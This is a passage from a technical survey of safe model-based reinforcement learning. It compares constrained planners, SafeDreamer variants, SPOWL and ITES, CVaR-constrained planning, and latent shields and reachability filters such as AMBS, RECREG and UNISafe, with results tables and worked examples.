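Suppose k = 2 and five sequences have predicted returns of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, with costs of 6, 1.5, 4, 0.5 and 1. With a limit of 2, three sequences are safe, and the elites are those with returns of 8 and 5. With a limit of 0.6, only one sequence is safe, so the elites are the two with the lowest costs, which have returns of 5 and 3. In the next round, the agent then searches for safer plans before it searches for plans with higher returns. The agent always has an action to take, even if no safe plan exists.

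The rule in step 5 comes from Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They applied it to the parameters of a whole policy rather than to action sequences, with a limit on expected cost. In four simulated navigation tasks, their method started from policies that exceeded the limit and found policies within it. The method of Achiam and colleagues needed many more samples or settled on a policy over the limit. When Wen and Topcu started from a safe policy, their search exceeded the limit for a while before returning, which does no harm if the search runs inside the model. They prove that the search converges, though possibly only to a local optimum, but the proof requires the number of samples per round to keep growing, so it doesn't cover a planner that stops after a few rounds.

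In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) moved the rule into a planner with a learned model. Their agent works from the relative coordinates of nearby objects and looks eight steps ahead. It averages the rewards predicted by an ensemble of four or five networks, but takes the highest predicted cost at each step. Using the highest cost makes the planner pessimistic about epistemic uncertainty, as in LAMBDA.

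They also explain why discarding unsafe sequences is better than penalising them. Suppose the robot is close to an obstacle and only four of the sampled sequences are safe, steering 30 degrees to the left on average. With a large penalty and 12 elites, the four safe sequences rank first, but eight unsafe ones fill the remaining places. If those eight steer 6 degrees to the left on average, the next round is centred on 14 degrees and may consist mostly of collisions. If the unsafe sequences are discarded, the next round is centred on 30 degrees.

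Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules using the same model and settings. They counted unsafe steps during the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. In the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, the planner that discards unsafe sequences took 16 unsafe steps, while the planner that penalizes them took 184. In level 2, the counts were 231 and 746. The planner that discards unsafe sequences earned slightly less reward.

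Their version of step 5 protects less against small samples, because it ranks by cost only if no sequence is safe. If exactly one is safe, it becomes the only elite, so the spread drops to zero and the search stops at that sequence.

### SafeDreamer's planner

SafeDreamer brings this method to a latent world model and camera images. Huang and colleagues built three variants, all of which constrain mean cost.

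The first variant, OSRP (online safety-reward planning), uses only the planner. At each decision it samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps, refines the sampling distribution six times, and ranks the safe sequences by predicted reward plus the reward critic's estimate of later reward. It can add proposals from an actor trained only for reward, which speeds up the search. The published settings add 25 proposals when the agent works from sensor readings and none when it works from images.

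OSRP executes an action from a sequence newly sampled from the final distribution, so the planner has never evaluated that exact sequence. The planner of Liu, Zhou and colleagues instead returns the best sequence it has evaluated.

A plan of 15 steps doesn't show what a whole episode will cost. OSRP therefore scales up the predicted cost and accepts a sequence if

(predicted cost over H steps / H) · L < d,

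where L is the length of the episode and d is the budget. Huang and colleagues use this estimate for the check, and not the cost critic, to keep the critic's errors out of it.

The formula assumes that the rest of the episode will be like the next few steps. With H = 15, L = 1,000 and a budget of 2, a plan passes if its predicted cost is below 0.03. A single step that is certain to be unsafe counts as 67 per episode, so the planner would reject the plan even with the usual budget of 25. A robot that could get out of a tight corner by briefly touching a vase, at a cost of 1, would have to find another way or fall back on the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The formula also ignores any cost already incurred in the episode.

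The scaling also magnifies the small positive costs that the cost head predicts in safe states. If it predicts 0.002 per step, the estimated cost for the episode reaches 2 and no plan satisfies the cost constraint.

The opposite error, accepting an unsafe plan, is more dangerous. If the robot is in open space but moving too fast to stop before a wall 20 steps away, the predicted cost over 15 steps is zero and the plan passes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can fail when the robot needs to detect a hazard earlier than the planning horizon allows.

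### Adding a multiplier, or training an actor instead

The second variant, OSRP-Lag, addresses this short-sightedness. It keeps the same check, but when enough sequences pass, it ranks them by

predicted return − λ · predicted long-term cost,

where the long-term cost includes the cost critic's estimate. A plan that ends with the robot speeding towards a wall can therefore rank below a slower one. The PID rule described earlier sets the multiplier λ from the costs of real episodes. The published settings cap λ at 0.1, so a predicted cost of 5 lowers a plan's score by at most 0.5.

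The third variant, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning), trains an actor on imagined trajectories with the augmented Lagrangian. The actor then chooses each action directly, without planning. In training, the agent adds up the long-term cost estimates along the 15 imagined steps and treats the total as the cost of the episode. If each estimate is 0.2, the total is 3, which is over a budget of 2. Summing the estimates makes the actor more cautious than the stated budget requires, and Huang and colleagues found that it brought the cost closer to zero.

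### Which variant won

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five camera tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, four with the Point robot (Goal at levels 1 and 2, Push and Button at level 1) and one with the Car robot (Goal at level 1). They trained each agent five times, for 2 million steps each time. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent lower cost. Both agents had a cost budget of 2 and received front and rear camera views. They use different generations of Dreamer, so part of the improvement may come from a better world model rather than from how SafeDreamer handles the constraint.

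No variant was best on every task. In the Button task, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it predicts the obstacles' movements anew at every step. In the Push task, the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this, but the two planners had difficulty finding it. A set of 500 random action sequences is unlikely to include such a precise manoeuvre, whereas an actor can improve it gradually over training. In the level 2 Goal task, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more conservative than OSRP because its ranking includes long-term cost.

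Huang and colleagues also tested a constrained cross-entropy planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model and had no critics. It still struggled to stay safe in the Button task, even though it could predict the next 15 steps perfectly. This shows how much the short horizon matters, although the planner also had only 150 sequences to choose from.

BSRP-Lag also did well in driving. On a simulated racetrack with camera images, its cost was 0.43 per episode, compared with 56.4 for DreamerV3, which ignores cost. Its return was lower, at 25.3 compared with 32.2. In a simulator with traffic, it reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2.

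"Nearly zero cost" describes these agents after training. SafeDreamer first collects data with a random policy, and its actor or planner then acts in the real environment while the cost head is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, a later comparison by other researchers, reports cost both during and after training for a SafeDreamer agent that uses sensor readings. In the level 2 Goal task, the agent's final cost was zero, but over 5 million training steps it averaged 22 unsafe steps per 1,000, or about 110,000 in total.

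### SPOWL: a limit that follows the policy

A fixed cost limit works poorly while the planner is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* shows this with limits from 1 to 25 on a cost estimate that includes the critic. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic predicts a high cost for nearly everything and no plan meets the limit. The agent makes little progress until the estimates fall. Raising the limit allows more exploration but causes many more violations. Leaving the critic out of the estimate doesn't solve the problem, because with a planning horizon of three steps, a limit of 1 would still permit about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode.

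The agent in that paper, SPOWL, takes its limit from its own policy. It uses a model like TD-MPC2 and trains a policy with the augmented Lagrangian and a budget of 0.1 on the cost critic's estimate. At each decision it then

1. imagines several three-step trajectories under the policy, and computes their average return and average cost;
2. keeps the action sequences that have at least that return and at most that cost, and refines the search around the best of them;
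3. compares the plan's first action with the policy's action, and executes the planned one only if the critics rate it at least as good on both reward and cost.

The limit is relative to the average cost of the policy's trajectories, so it tightens as the policy becomes safer. If that average is 10, a plan with a cost of 9 passes even if it exceeds the budget, because the budget constrains the planner only through the policy.

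SPOWL earned far more reward than SafeDreamer after 5 million steps with sensor readings:

| Task | Return, SPOWL | Return, SafeDreamer | Final cost, SPOWL | Final cost, SafeDreamer | Unsafe steps per 1,000 in training, SPOWL | Same, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Point Goal 2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Point Push 1 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
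| Point Button 1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 26.9 | 15.9 |
| Car Goal 1 | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 26.0 |

SafeDreamer's low costs in the Button and Doggo tasks come with almost no reward, so it had hardly learned those tasks. SPOWL was more dangerous than SafeDreamer during training in four of the six tasks. The paper also includes a task with the Ant robot, but SafeDreamer needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the Ant's can end sooner. SPOWL doesn't yet work from images.

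SPOWL chose more than 60 per cent of its actions by planning. Planning alone did well in the simple Goal task with the Point robot, but with the four-legged Doggo, the policy alone learned much faster. In the Push task, combining planning with the policy earned much more reward than using either alone, whereas SafeDreamer's planners had difficulty. One likely reason is that SPOWL's search includes sequences from a trained policy, while SafeDreamer's search with camera images starts from random ones.

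### Switching actors and choosing subgoals

*Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, replaces the search with a choice between two actors: a control actor trained only for reward and a safe actor trained to reduce cost. At each step, the agent uses the world model to predict the cost of following the control actor for the next H steps. If that cost exceeds a threshold, the safe actor chooses the action instead. To keep the safe actor useful, a separate network learns to tell the two actors' actions apart, and training rewards the safe actor for actions that resemble the control actor's.

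This needs one imagined trajectory per decision instead of thousands. But the agent doesn't check whether the safe actor can still avoid the hazard, so the switch may come too late. The threshold also has to be much lower than an ordinary episode budget. The sum covers the current step and 15 imagined steps, each with a cost of at most 1, so it can't exceed 16, and a threshold of 25 would never trigger the switch.

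Oseni and colleagues tested the agent with camera images as input, on one task with two robots, Point and Car, which earn reward for circling and incur a cost outside a boundary. The agent reached nearly zero cost within 1 million steps. With as little as a twentieth of the interaction, it exceeded the final performance of model-free agents trained for 10 million steps. They did not compare it with SafeDreamer or any other agent with a world model.

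In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) present ITES, an agent that divides long tasks into subgoals. A high-level policy regularly chooses a subgoal about ten steps away, and a low-level policy moves the robot towards it. A cost model estimates whether each subgoal is safe, and a critic with a Lagrange multiplier limits the mean cost of the rest of the episode. The path to a safe subgoal can still be dangerous, so the low-level policy also trains on imagined rollouts. Each rollout lasts a random number of steps, fewer than ten, and the policy is penalised if the state it reaches looks unsafe. The world model predicts the robot's physical state directly, without a latent state. ITES uses these rollouts only in training and doesn't check actions before executing them.

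They compared ITES with SafeDreamer in two mazes with a four-legged robot and in a task where an arm pushes an object, with five runs each:

| Task | Budget | Success, ITES | Cost, ITES | Success, SafeDreamer | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

In the mazes, the reward depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so an agent without subgoals has to accept a lower reward for a while to get around a wall. Much of the difference in success comes from the hierarchy rather than imagination. In the C-shaped maze, two hierarchical agents without the imagined safety check succeeded about as often as ITES, but ITES had 42 per cent lower cost. Its cost in that maze had a standard deviation of 17.3, so some runs probably exceeded the budget of 25.

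ITES also earned more reward than SafeDreamer in the ordinary Goal tasks (19.6 against 12 with the Point robot), with a cost budget of 40. But the two agents may not have had the same budget, because SafeDreamer's figures for those tasks are the same as in the SPOWL comparison, where its costs were much lower than 40.

### A risk level inside the planner

All the planners above limit the mean of the predicted cost or its worst value over an ensemble. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) adds an adjustable risk level to a planner. A simulated robot arm has to insert a box into a partly filled slot, with 8.75 mm to spare on each side. The camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The slot doesn't move, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

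The planner represents its belief about the slot by 16 possible versions of it. At each decision, it

1. draws 64 sequences of 12 actions;
2. simulates each sequence with each of the 16 slots, which takes 1,024 rollouts;
3. records the smallest safety margin M in each rollout, based on clearance and contact force, where a negative M is a violation;
4. computes CVaR_α(−M) over the 16 rollouts of each sequence, and adds a large penalty to the sequence's score if the result is above zero;
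5. averages the sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with better scores.

Besides this constraint, the score includes the mean and the CVaR of the task cost. The baseline, which Enwerem and colleagues call chance-constrained, plans with only the average slot position and a small tolerance on the margin. In terms of α as the worst fraction, the results were:

| Planner | Success | Trials with outside contact | Largest contact force |
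|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 55% | 27% | 1,118 N |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 73% | 0% | 0 N |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 82% | 0% | 0 N |
| Chance-constrained | 50% | 0% | 1 N |

Caution can improve the task result here too, because a box that hits the edge of the slot doesn't go in. But each CVaR setting had only 11 trials, so the rise from 6 successes to 9, or 55 to 82 per cent, could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.36). So could the difference between 3 trials with contact and none (p = 0.21). The baseline differs from the other planners in several ways, so its lower success rate doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR.

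With 16 rollouts, the planner also can't represent the smaller risk levels exactly. It rounds up the number of rollouts in the tail, so at α = 0.1 it averages the worst two, and at α = 0.05 it takes the single worst, which corresponds to α = 1/16.

If a plan meets the exact CVaR constraint, its margin stays non-negative with probability at least 1 − α. The planner solves a new problem every 50 milliseconds, so the bound over T decisions falls to 1 − Tα. At α = 0.1, this reaches zero after ten decisions, or half a second. The penalty in step 4 also doesn't strictly enforce the constraint.

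### Planning compared with background training

Planning takes far more computing time per action than running a trained actor. SafeDreamer's planner predicts 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, or 45,000 latent steps per action, while BSRP-Lag's actor needs one pass through a small network. Huang and colleagues added BSRP-Lag for tasks that need fast reactions. Enwerem and colleagues' planner took about 1.2 seconds for each 50-millisecond step, 24 times too slow for real-time use, though it ran a full physics simulator on a single processor core. Background training moves this computation to the training stage, which can also take a long time. In the maze tasks, SafeDreamer took 72 hours to train on the same graphics card that trained ITES in 24.

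Both approaches use only short imagined rollouts. Gorbov and colleagues could not extend theirs beyond ten steps because the model's predictions diverged. A cost critic can estimate the costs after a rollout ends, but its estimates are for the policy it learned from. If a planner keeps choosing different actions, its future costs may differ from those estimates. In background training, the critic estimates costs for the same policy that is being trained, although its estimates lag behind as the policy changes.

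Planning has a clear advantage when someone changes the budget or risk level after training, because a planner can apply the new limit at its next decision. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier need their cost target in advance. A trained actor would need more training to follow a new limit, unless it had received the risk level as an input from the start, as Tang and colleagues' driving agent did.

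A planner has to simulate each action sequence several times to take a risk level into account, but SafeDreamer's planner simulates each one only once. If a moving obstacle has a 20 per cent chance of entering the robot's path, a plan that uses that path will look safe in four rollouts out of five. At α = 0.05, where the tail is the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, the planner would need 20 rollouts per sequence for the tail to contain even one. This would raise SafeDreamer's predicted steps per decision from 45,000 to 900,000. MUARL, which plans under separate limits on cost and model uncertainty, would also need repeated rollouts to control the tail of chance outcomes.

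If an operator relaxes the risk level α after training, the planner will accept routes closer to hazards. The model stays the same, and an agent that trained cautiously will have recorded little data near hazards.

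## Shields and filters that overrule unsafe actions

A planner searches for a new action at every step. A shield, also called a safety filter, leaves the trained policy in charge and steps in only when it has to. The task policy, which is trained for reward, proposes an action, and the shield uses the world model to imagine what would follow. If the estimated chance of a violation is above a set level, a backup policy chooses the action instead. (Nightmare Dreamer switches between two actors in much the same way, but compares a predicted cost with its threshold.)

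Shields come from formal verification. In the classical version, engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic and supply a model of the relevant dynamics, and an algorithm works out in advance which actions to block. The resulting shield is provably correct for that model. Shields are attractive for reinforcement learning because the unsafe actions an agent has to take, especially while exploring, limit the method's use in safety-critical systems, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes. But no ready-made model covers everything a robot's camera might see, so more recent shields learn one.

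### A violation probability and a CVaR

A shield requires p ≤ Δ, where p is the chance of at least one unsafe step in the next T steps and Δ is a level the designer chooses. This is a chance constraint with a budget of zero, so unlike a limit on CVaR, it does not depend on how bad a violation is.

Suppose two actions each carry a 5 per cent chance of an accident in the next 30 steps. In the first action's accident, the robot brushes a vase for one step. In the second's, it spends 20 steps pressed against a pillar. With Δ = 0.1, a shield allows both actions. At a risk level of α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.5 for the first action and 10 for the second, so a CVaR budget of 5 over those 30 steps would rule out only the second.

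The difference disappears if a violation ends the episode. The cost is then either 0 or 1, so a limit on CVaR is just a limit on p.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, built a shield on Dreamer's world model. They added a head that predicts whether a latent state breaks the safety rule. For each proposed action, the agent

1. imagines several short trajectories that begin with this action and continue under the task policy, with a little noise;
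2. computes the fraction that contain a predicted violation;
3. executes the action if the fraction is within the limit, and otherwise tries other actions until it finds one that passes.

If no action passes, the agent picks one at random.

The main test used a grid world that the agent saw as images, with 20 imagined trajectories of only two steps each. When the layout was fixed, the shield cut violations after training from 2.25 to 0.30 per episode, and total violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262. When the layout changed, violations after training fell from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode, but the training total fell only slightly, from 15,309 to 14,018. An older type of shield that looks ahead in the true simulator allowed no violations in either grid, though its agents earned less reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that a learned shield lacks the formal guarantee, and that without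 pre-training the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are.

### Approximate model-based shielding

A shield that looks only two steps ahead can let an agent enter a state from which it can't avoid harm. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot next to a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. If the robot looks only two squares ahead, it sees the belt but not the acid, and once it is on the belt it can't get off. Goodall and Belardinelli used cost critics to estimate costs beyond the end of the rollout, and replaced the trial-and-error search for another action with a backup policy trained only to reduce cost.

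Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a general method, AMBS, which they run on DreamerV3. At each real step, the agent

1. takes the proposed action in the world model and follows the task policy for the rest of 15 steps, 512 times over;
2. adds up the discounted predicted cost of each rollout, including the lower of two cost critics' estimates at the end;
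3. counts a rollout as safe if its total is below γᵀ⁻¹C, where C is the cost of a violation and T = 30 is the look-ahead;
4. executes the action if the safe fraction is at least 1 − Δ + ε, and otherwise takes the backup policy's action.

Here ε allows for sampling error. With the paper's settings of Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, the backup policy takes over if more than 5 of the 512 rollouts are unsafe.

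The limit in step 3 makes sense when a violation is certain, because any violation within 30 steps adds at least γ²⁹C to the total. But the critics estimate an average over possible futures. With C = 10 and γ = 0.997, the limit is 9.2. If half of the possible futures after the rollout lead to a violation, the critics' estimate is about 5, so the rollout counts as safe. The longer look-ahead therefore detects the danger in the conveyor belt example but can miss a 50% chance of a crash.

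AMBS had fewer violations during training than plain DreamerV3 on each of five Atari games. In *KungFuMaster*, AMBS had 10,936 violations, compared with 427,476 for DreamerV3 and 567,559 for a version with an augmented Lagrangian. In *Seaquest*, AMBS reduced violations from 73,641 to 40,147 and raised the best score from 4,860 to 145,550. The gain in score probably reflects the choice of games, since staying safe in them also helps the agent win. Each agent was trained only once per game, so luck may explain some of the differences.

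### How many rollouts a check needs

Each rollout is either safe or unsafe, so estimating p is like estimating the bias of a coin. If p̂ is the unsafe fraction in m independent rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable chance of a larger error, and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating p to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence means setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so m must be at least 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, or 185 rollouts. An accuracy of 0.01 requires about 18,400, a hundred times as many. The number of rollouts needed does not depend on the size of the latent state, and a world model can run them in parallel.

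The p in this formula is the probability *in the model*, so more rollouts don't correct the model's errors. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the result to the real environment by assuming that, in every state, the model's next-step probabilities are within ε/n of the real ones (in total variation distance), where n is the number of steps. They also raise the number of rollouts to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or 738 in this example. With 30 steps, the model may be wrong by at most a third of a percentage point per step. This limit is slightly too loose, because errors of that size can add up to almost ε over n steps, which leaves no room for sampling error. A limit of ε/(2n) would leave half of ε for sampling error. DreamerV3's training pushes the model's predictions towards its encodings of real images, but it doesn't guarantee that the model meets either limit.

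### When the policy and the shield pull in different directions

AMBS worked less smoothly in Safety Gym, where the shortest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that returns varied widely. They suggest this is because the task policy keeps driving at the hazard and the backup policy keeps braking, but neither takes the robot around it.

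The proposed remedy gives the task policy some information about safety. The simplest version subtracts a weighted estimate of future cost from the return. Two others also reduce the influence of reward earned through unsafe behaviour, so the policy learns little from a high-reward shortcut through a hazard.

In the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, the three shielded agents had between 9,354 and 13,937 violations in a million training steps, averaged over five runs. DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian had 24,996 violations and a slightly higher return, at 19.2 against 17.3 to 18.2. The shield reduced return more in level 2, from 15.8 to between 9.2 and 10.6, while violations fell from 52,157 to about 30,000. When training in level 1 continued to ten million steps, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable and ended with a return of 16.6, while the other two reached 19.5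 and 18.7.

### RECREG: testing whether the backup could still cope

AMBS continues each rollout with the task policy, so it intervenes whenever the task policy is heading towards danger, even if the danger is distant or easy to avoid. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), each rollout takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a pillar and the backup policy can stop it in three. AMBS may take over at once, because the task policy is going to hit the pillar. RECREG lets the robot continue until the last point from which the backup policy can reliably stop it.

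RECREG also handles rules that depend on the past. In *Seaquest*, for example, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A small automaton counts the steps and signals a violation if the submarine hasn't surfaced in time, and the world model learns to predict that signal from its latent state.

The main theorem concerns an ideal shield that has access to the true risk of each action. The shield gives each time step t a risk limit εₜ, and these limits must add up to no more than ε. If the backup policy's risk from the starting state is also below ε, the theorem bounds the chance of a violation in the whole episode by ε. But the proof leaves out the risk from the backup policy before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε = 0.05, and the shield starts with the backup policy, which has a 4.9 per cent chance of a violation on its first step and none later. If the limit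 at the next step is 4 per cent and the task policy uses nearly all of it, the total is about 8.7 per cent, which exceeds ε but is within the limit of 2ε that the argument does support.

The version with DreamerV3 follows the theorem less closely. It applies a limit of 0.01 at every step, and over an episode of 1,000 steps these limits add up to 10, which is no useful bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. It also uses 512 rollouts per check, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.06 at 95 per cent confidence, six times the limit itself. The inequality is loose for rare events, so the estimates are more precise than this margin suggests. If none of the 512 rollouts contains a violation, the probability in the model is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But an action also passes with five violations, which is compatible with a probability of about 2 per cent.

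Goodall and Belardinelli compared four agents built on DreamerV3 in Safety Gym, with camera images and five training runs each:

| Agent | Point Goal 1, return | Violation rate | Point Goal 2, return | Violation rate | Car Goal 1, return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 22.2 | 0.0562 | 20.6 | 0.188 | 17.4 | 0.0836 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 0.0111 | 12.7 | 0.0337 | 11.2 | 0.0444 |
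| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.0038 | 6.4 | 0.0126 | 7.3 | 0.0055 |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.0050 | 7.9 | 0.0213 | 7.6 | 0.0037 |

In Point Goal 1, RECREG's violation rate was 91 per cent lower than that of unconstrained DreamerV3, and its return was 22 per cent lower. The Lagrangian agent's violation rate was 80 per cent lower and its return 14 per cent lower. In the two harder tasks, both shields reduced the return by more than half. RECREG's and AMBS's results are too close to distinguish, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, so these tasks don't confirm that testing the backup policy makes a shield less restrictive. The results in *Seaquest* give that idea some support. Under a rule about surfacing, oxygen and enemies, RECREG scored 3,140 and AMBS 2,350 with similar violation rates, but scores varied a lot between runs.

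### Latent reachability filters

A rollout measures the danger of following one particular policy. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds the states from which failure will follow *whatever* the agent does. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative if latent state z is a failure and positive otherwise. The value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

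where z′ is the state that follows z and a. V(z) is the worst margin that the agent will meet if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable.

A robot moving three cells per step that can slow down by one cell per step needs three free cells to stop, because it travels two more cells and then one after it starts braking. If there are only two free cells before a wall, it can't stop in time, so V is negative even though the robot hasn't touched anything and ℓ is still positive. A filter checks the value of the state that the proposed action leads to. If that value is too close to zero, the filter replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest value. Each state's value already includes what comes after it, so the equation extends the look-ahead as far as the model allows without one long rollout.

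*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes such a filter in the latent space of a world model. A classifier trained on labelled examples supplies ℓ, so a failure can be anything people can label, such as a spill, even if nobody can write an equation for it. Reinforcement learning in latent imagination then finds an approximate V and the corresponding policy, which serves as the backup. The robot needs no expert demonstrations of how to recover. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected motions that would have spilled the contents of a bag.

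V is a margin, so a designer can require more distance from failure but can't calculate a violation probability or a CVaR from V alone. The filter also fails if the latent state leaves out the hazard, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with hot wax.

### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A classifier learns only the kinds of failure in its training data, and a world model may predict a safe outcome for a situation unlike those it was trained on. UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, therefore also counts high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. Its reachability analysis covers both kinds of failure, so the filter acts before the robot reaches a known failure or a region from which it can't avoid unfamiliar states.

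This requires a threshold for "high" uncertainty, which UNISafe sets by conformal prediction, using recorded data that the model didn't train on. In a simple version, a designer takes 99 trajectories from this data, notes the highest uncertainty in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at most a 5 per cent chance of crossing it. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed hazards, because the model may assign low uncertainty to a new danger. Kim and colleagues limited misses instead, by calibrating on recorded spills.

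Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in simulation and on a camera-guided robot arm, where it detected potential hazards early and chose actions that kept the robot in familiar states. UNISafe also has a failure classifier, so Wang's finding that an uncertainty penalty probably increased collisions doesn't count against this design. The drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues found is a more serious concern, because it could prevent the filter from detecting an unfamiliar hazard.

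### Risk-Triggered Search

The filters above hand control to a separate policy, whereas Risk-Triggered Search, a method by Deng and colleagues, looks for a small correction to the original plan. The risk head described earlier scores each part of the plan. If every part passes, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, a cross-entropy search tries about 385 alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original. If none passes, the robot stops or takes the least risky option, depending on the settings.

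The definition of the "closest" safe action can determine whether a robot gets stuck. Suppose the plan drives straight into a wall at speed 1. By ordinary squared distance, stopping is a change of 1, while moving along the wall at speed w is a change of 1 + w². Stopping is therefore always the closest safe action, and the robot stalls. Deng and colleagues add the squared change in speed to the distance. Stopping then scores 1 + 1 = 2, and moving along the wall at half speed scores 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the robot keeps moving.

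They measured how often the agent reached its goal without breaking a rule on the way. Recovery-MPC, the closest alternative, switches between a task mode and a recovery mode:

| Simulated task | No filter | Recovery-MPC | Risk-Triggered Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Jointed arm | 8.5% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 50.0% | 58.1% | 77.3% |

Recovery-MPC and Risk-Triggered Search tie on the jointed arm because each does better on one measure. Recovery-MPC broke a rule in fewer runs (22 per cent against 38), but Risk-Triggered Search reached the goal more often (80 per cent against 68). Which method is better depends on how much harm a violation does.

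Searching only after an alarm reduced computing time by 18 to 70 per cent compared with searching at every step. The robot's behaviour was identical, because the search returns the passing plan closest to the original, and an original that passes is closest to itself. If the risk head wrongly passes a dangerous plan, searching at every step would therefore return the same dangerous plan.

### What a filter does to learning

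Like other forms of caution, a shield that works well deprives the world model of data about hazards. He et al. saw signs of this in the agent whose shield used the true simulator. That agent never entered an unsafe square, and its world model drew later frames less accurately than the latent-shield agent's did. They suggest that lack of experience with unsafe squares may be part of the reason.

If the violation head happens to begin by labelling every state unsafe, the shield blocks exploration, and the agent never collects the data that would correct the head. He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield gradually. In the grid world it was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until the 20th, on in every second until the 30th, and always on after that. These agents earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with a shield from the start. But they had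 no protection in the first 10 episodes, when they knew least, so a robot that trains among people would need to do its early training in a simulator or under supervision.

The agent also has to learn from the actions that the shield rejects. If it records only the backup policy's action, the task policy gets no signal that its own proposal was bad and will propose the same action again. He et al. replace the reward with a fixed penalty whenever the shield overrides an action. For environments small enough to store the value of every action in a table, Goodall and Belardinelli give rejected actions a value of zero. This works only if rewards are never negative, since otherwise a rejected action could have a higher value than every permitted one.

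A shield's effectiveness depends on its backup policy. In AMBS, this policy starts untrained, like the rest of the agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli claim safety after an intervention only once it has converged. Where engineers already have a reliable fallback, such as braking in a car, they can use that instead. In RECREG, a weak backup policy also makes the shield stricter, because fewer actions leave the robot in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.

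False alarms remain even with a perfect model, because each check estimates risk from a sample of rollouts. Goodall and Belardinelli describe two thresholds for intervening. A shield that intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds Δ − ε rarely misses a real danger but blocks some safe actions. One that intervenes only above Δ + ε rarely blocks safe actions but misses some real dangers. They choose the cautious rule. With AMBS's settings of Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, the cautious threshold is 1 per cent and the permissive one is 19 per cent. With about 18,400 rollouts per check, ε could fall to 0.01, which would move the thresholds to 9 and 11 per cent.

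## What can be proved about constraint satisfaction

An agent that trains in latent imagination compares its budget with a cost estimated from imagined trajectories, but the budget is meant to limit the cost in the real environment. A proof that the agent stays within budget has to account for everything that can make the estimated cost differ from the real one.

### Three errors between imagined and real cost

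Write ρ for the quantity that the budget limits, either the mean cost or its CVaR. For the policy that comes out of training,

real ρ − d = (real ρ − model's ρ) + (model's ρ − estimated ρ) + (estimated ρ − d).

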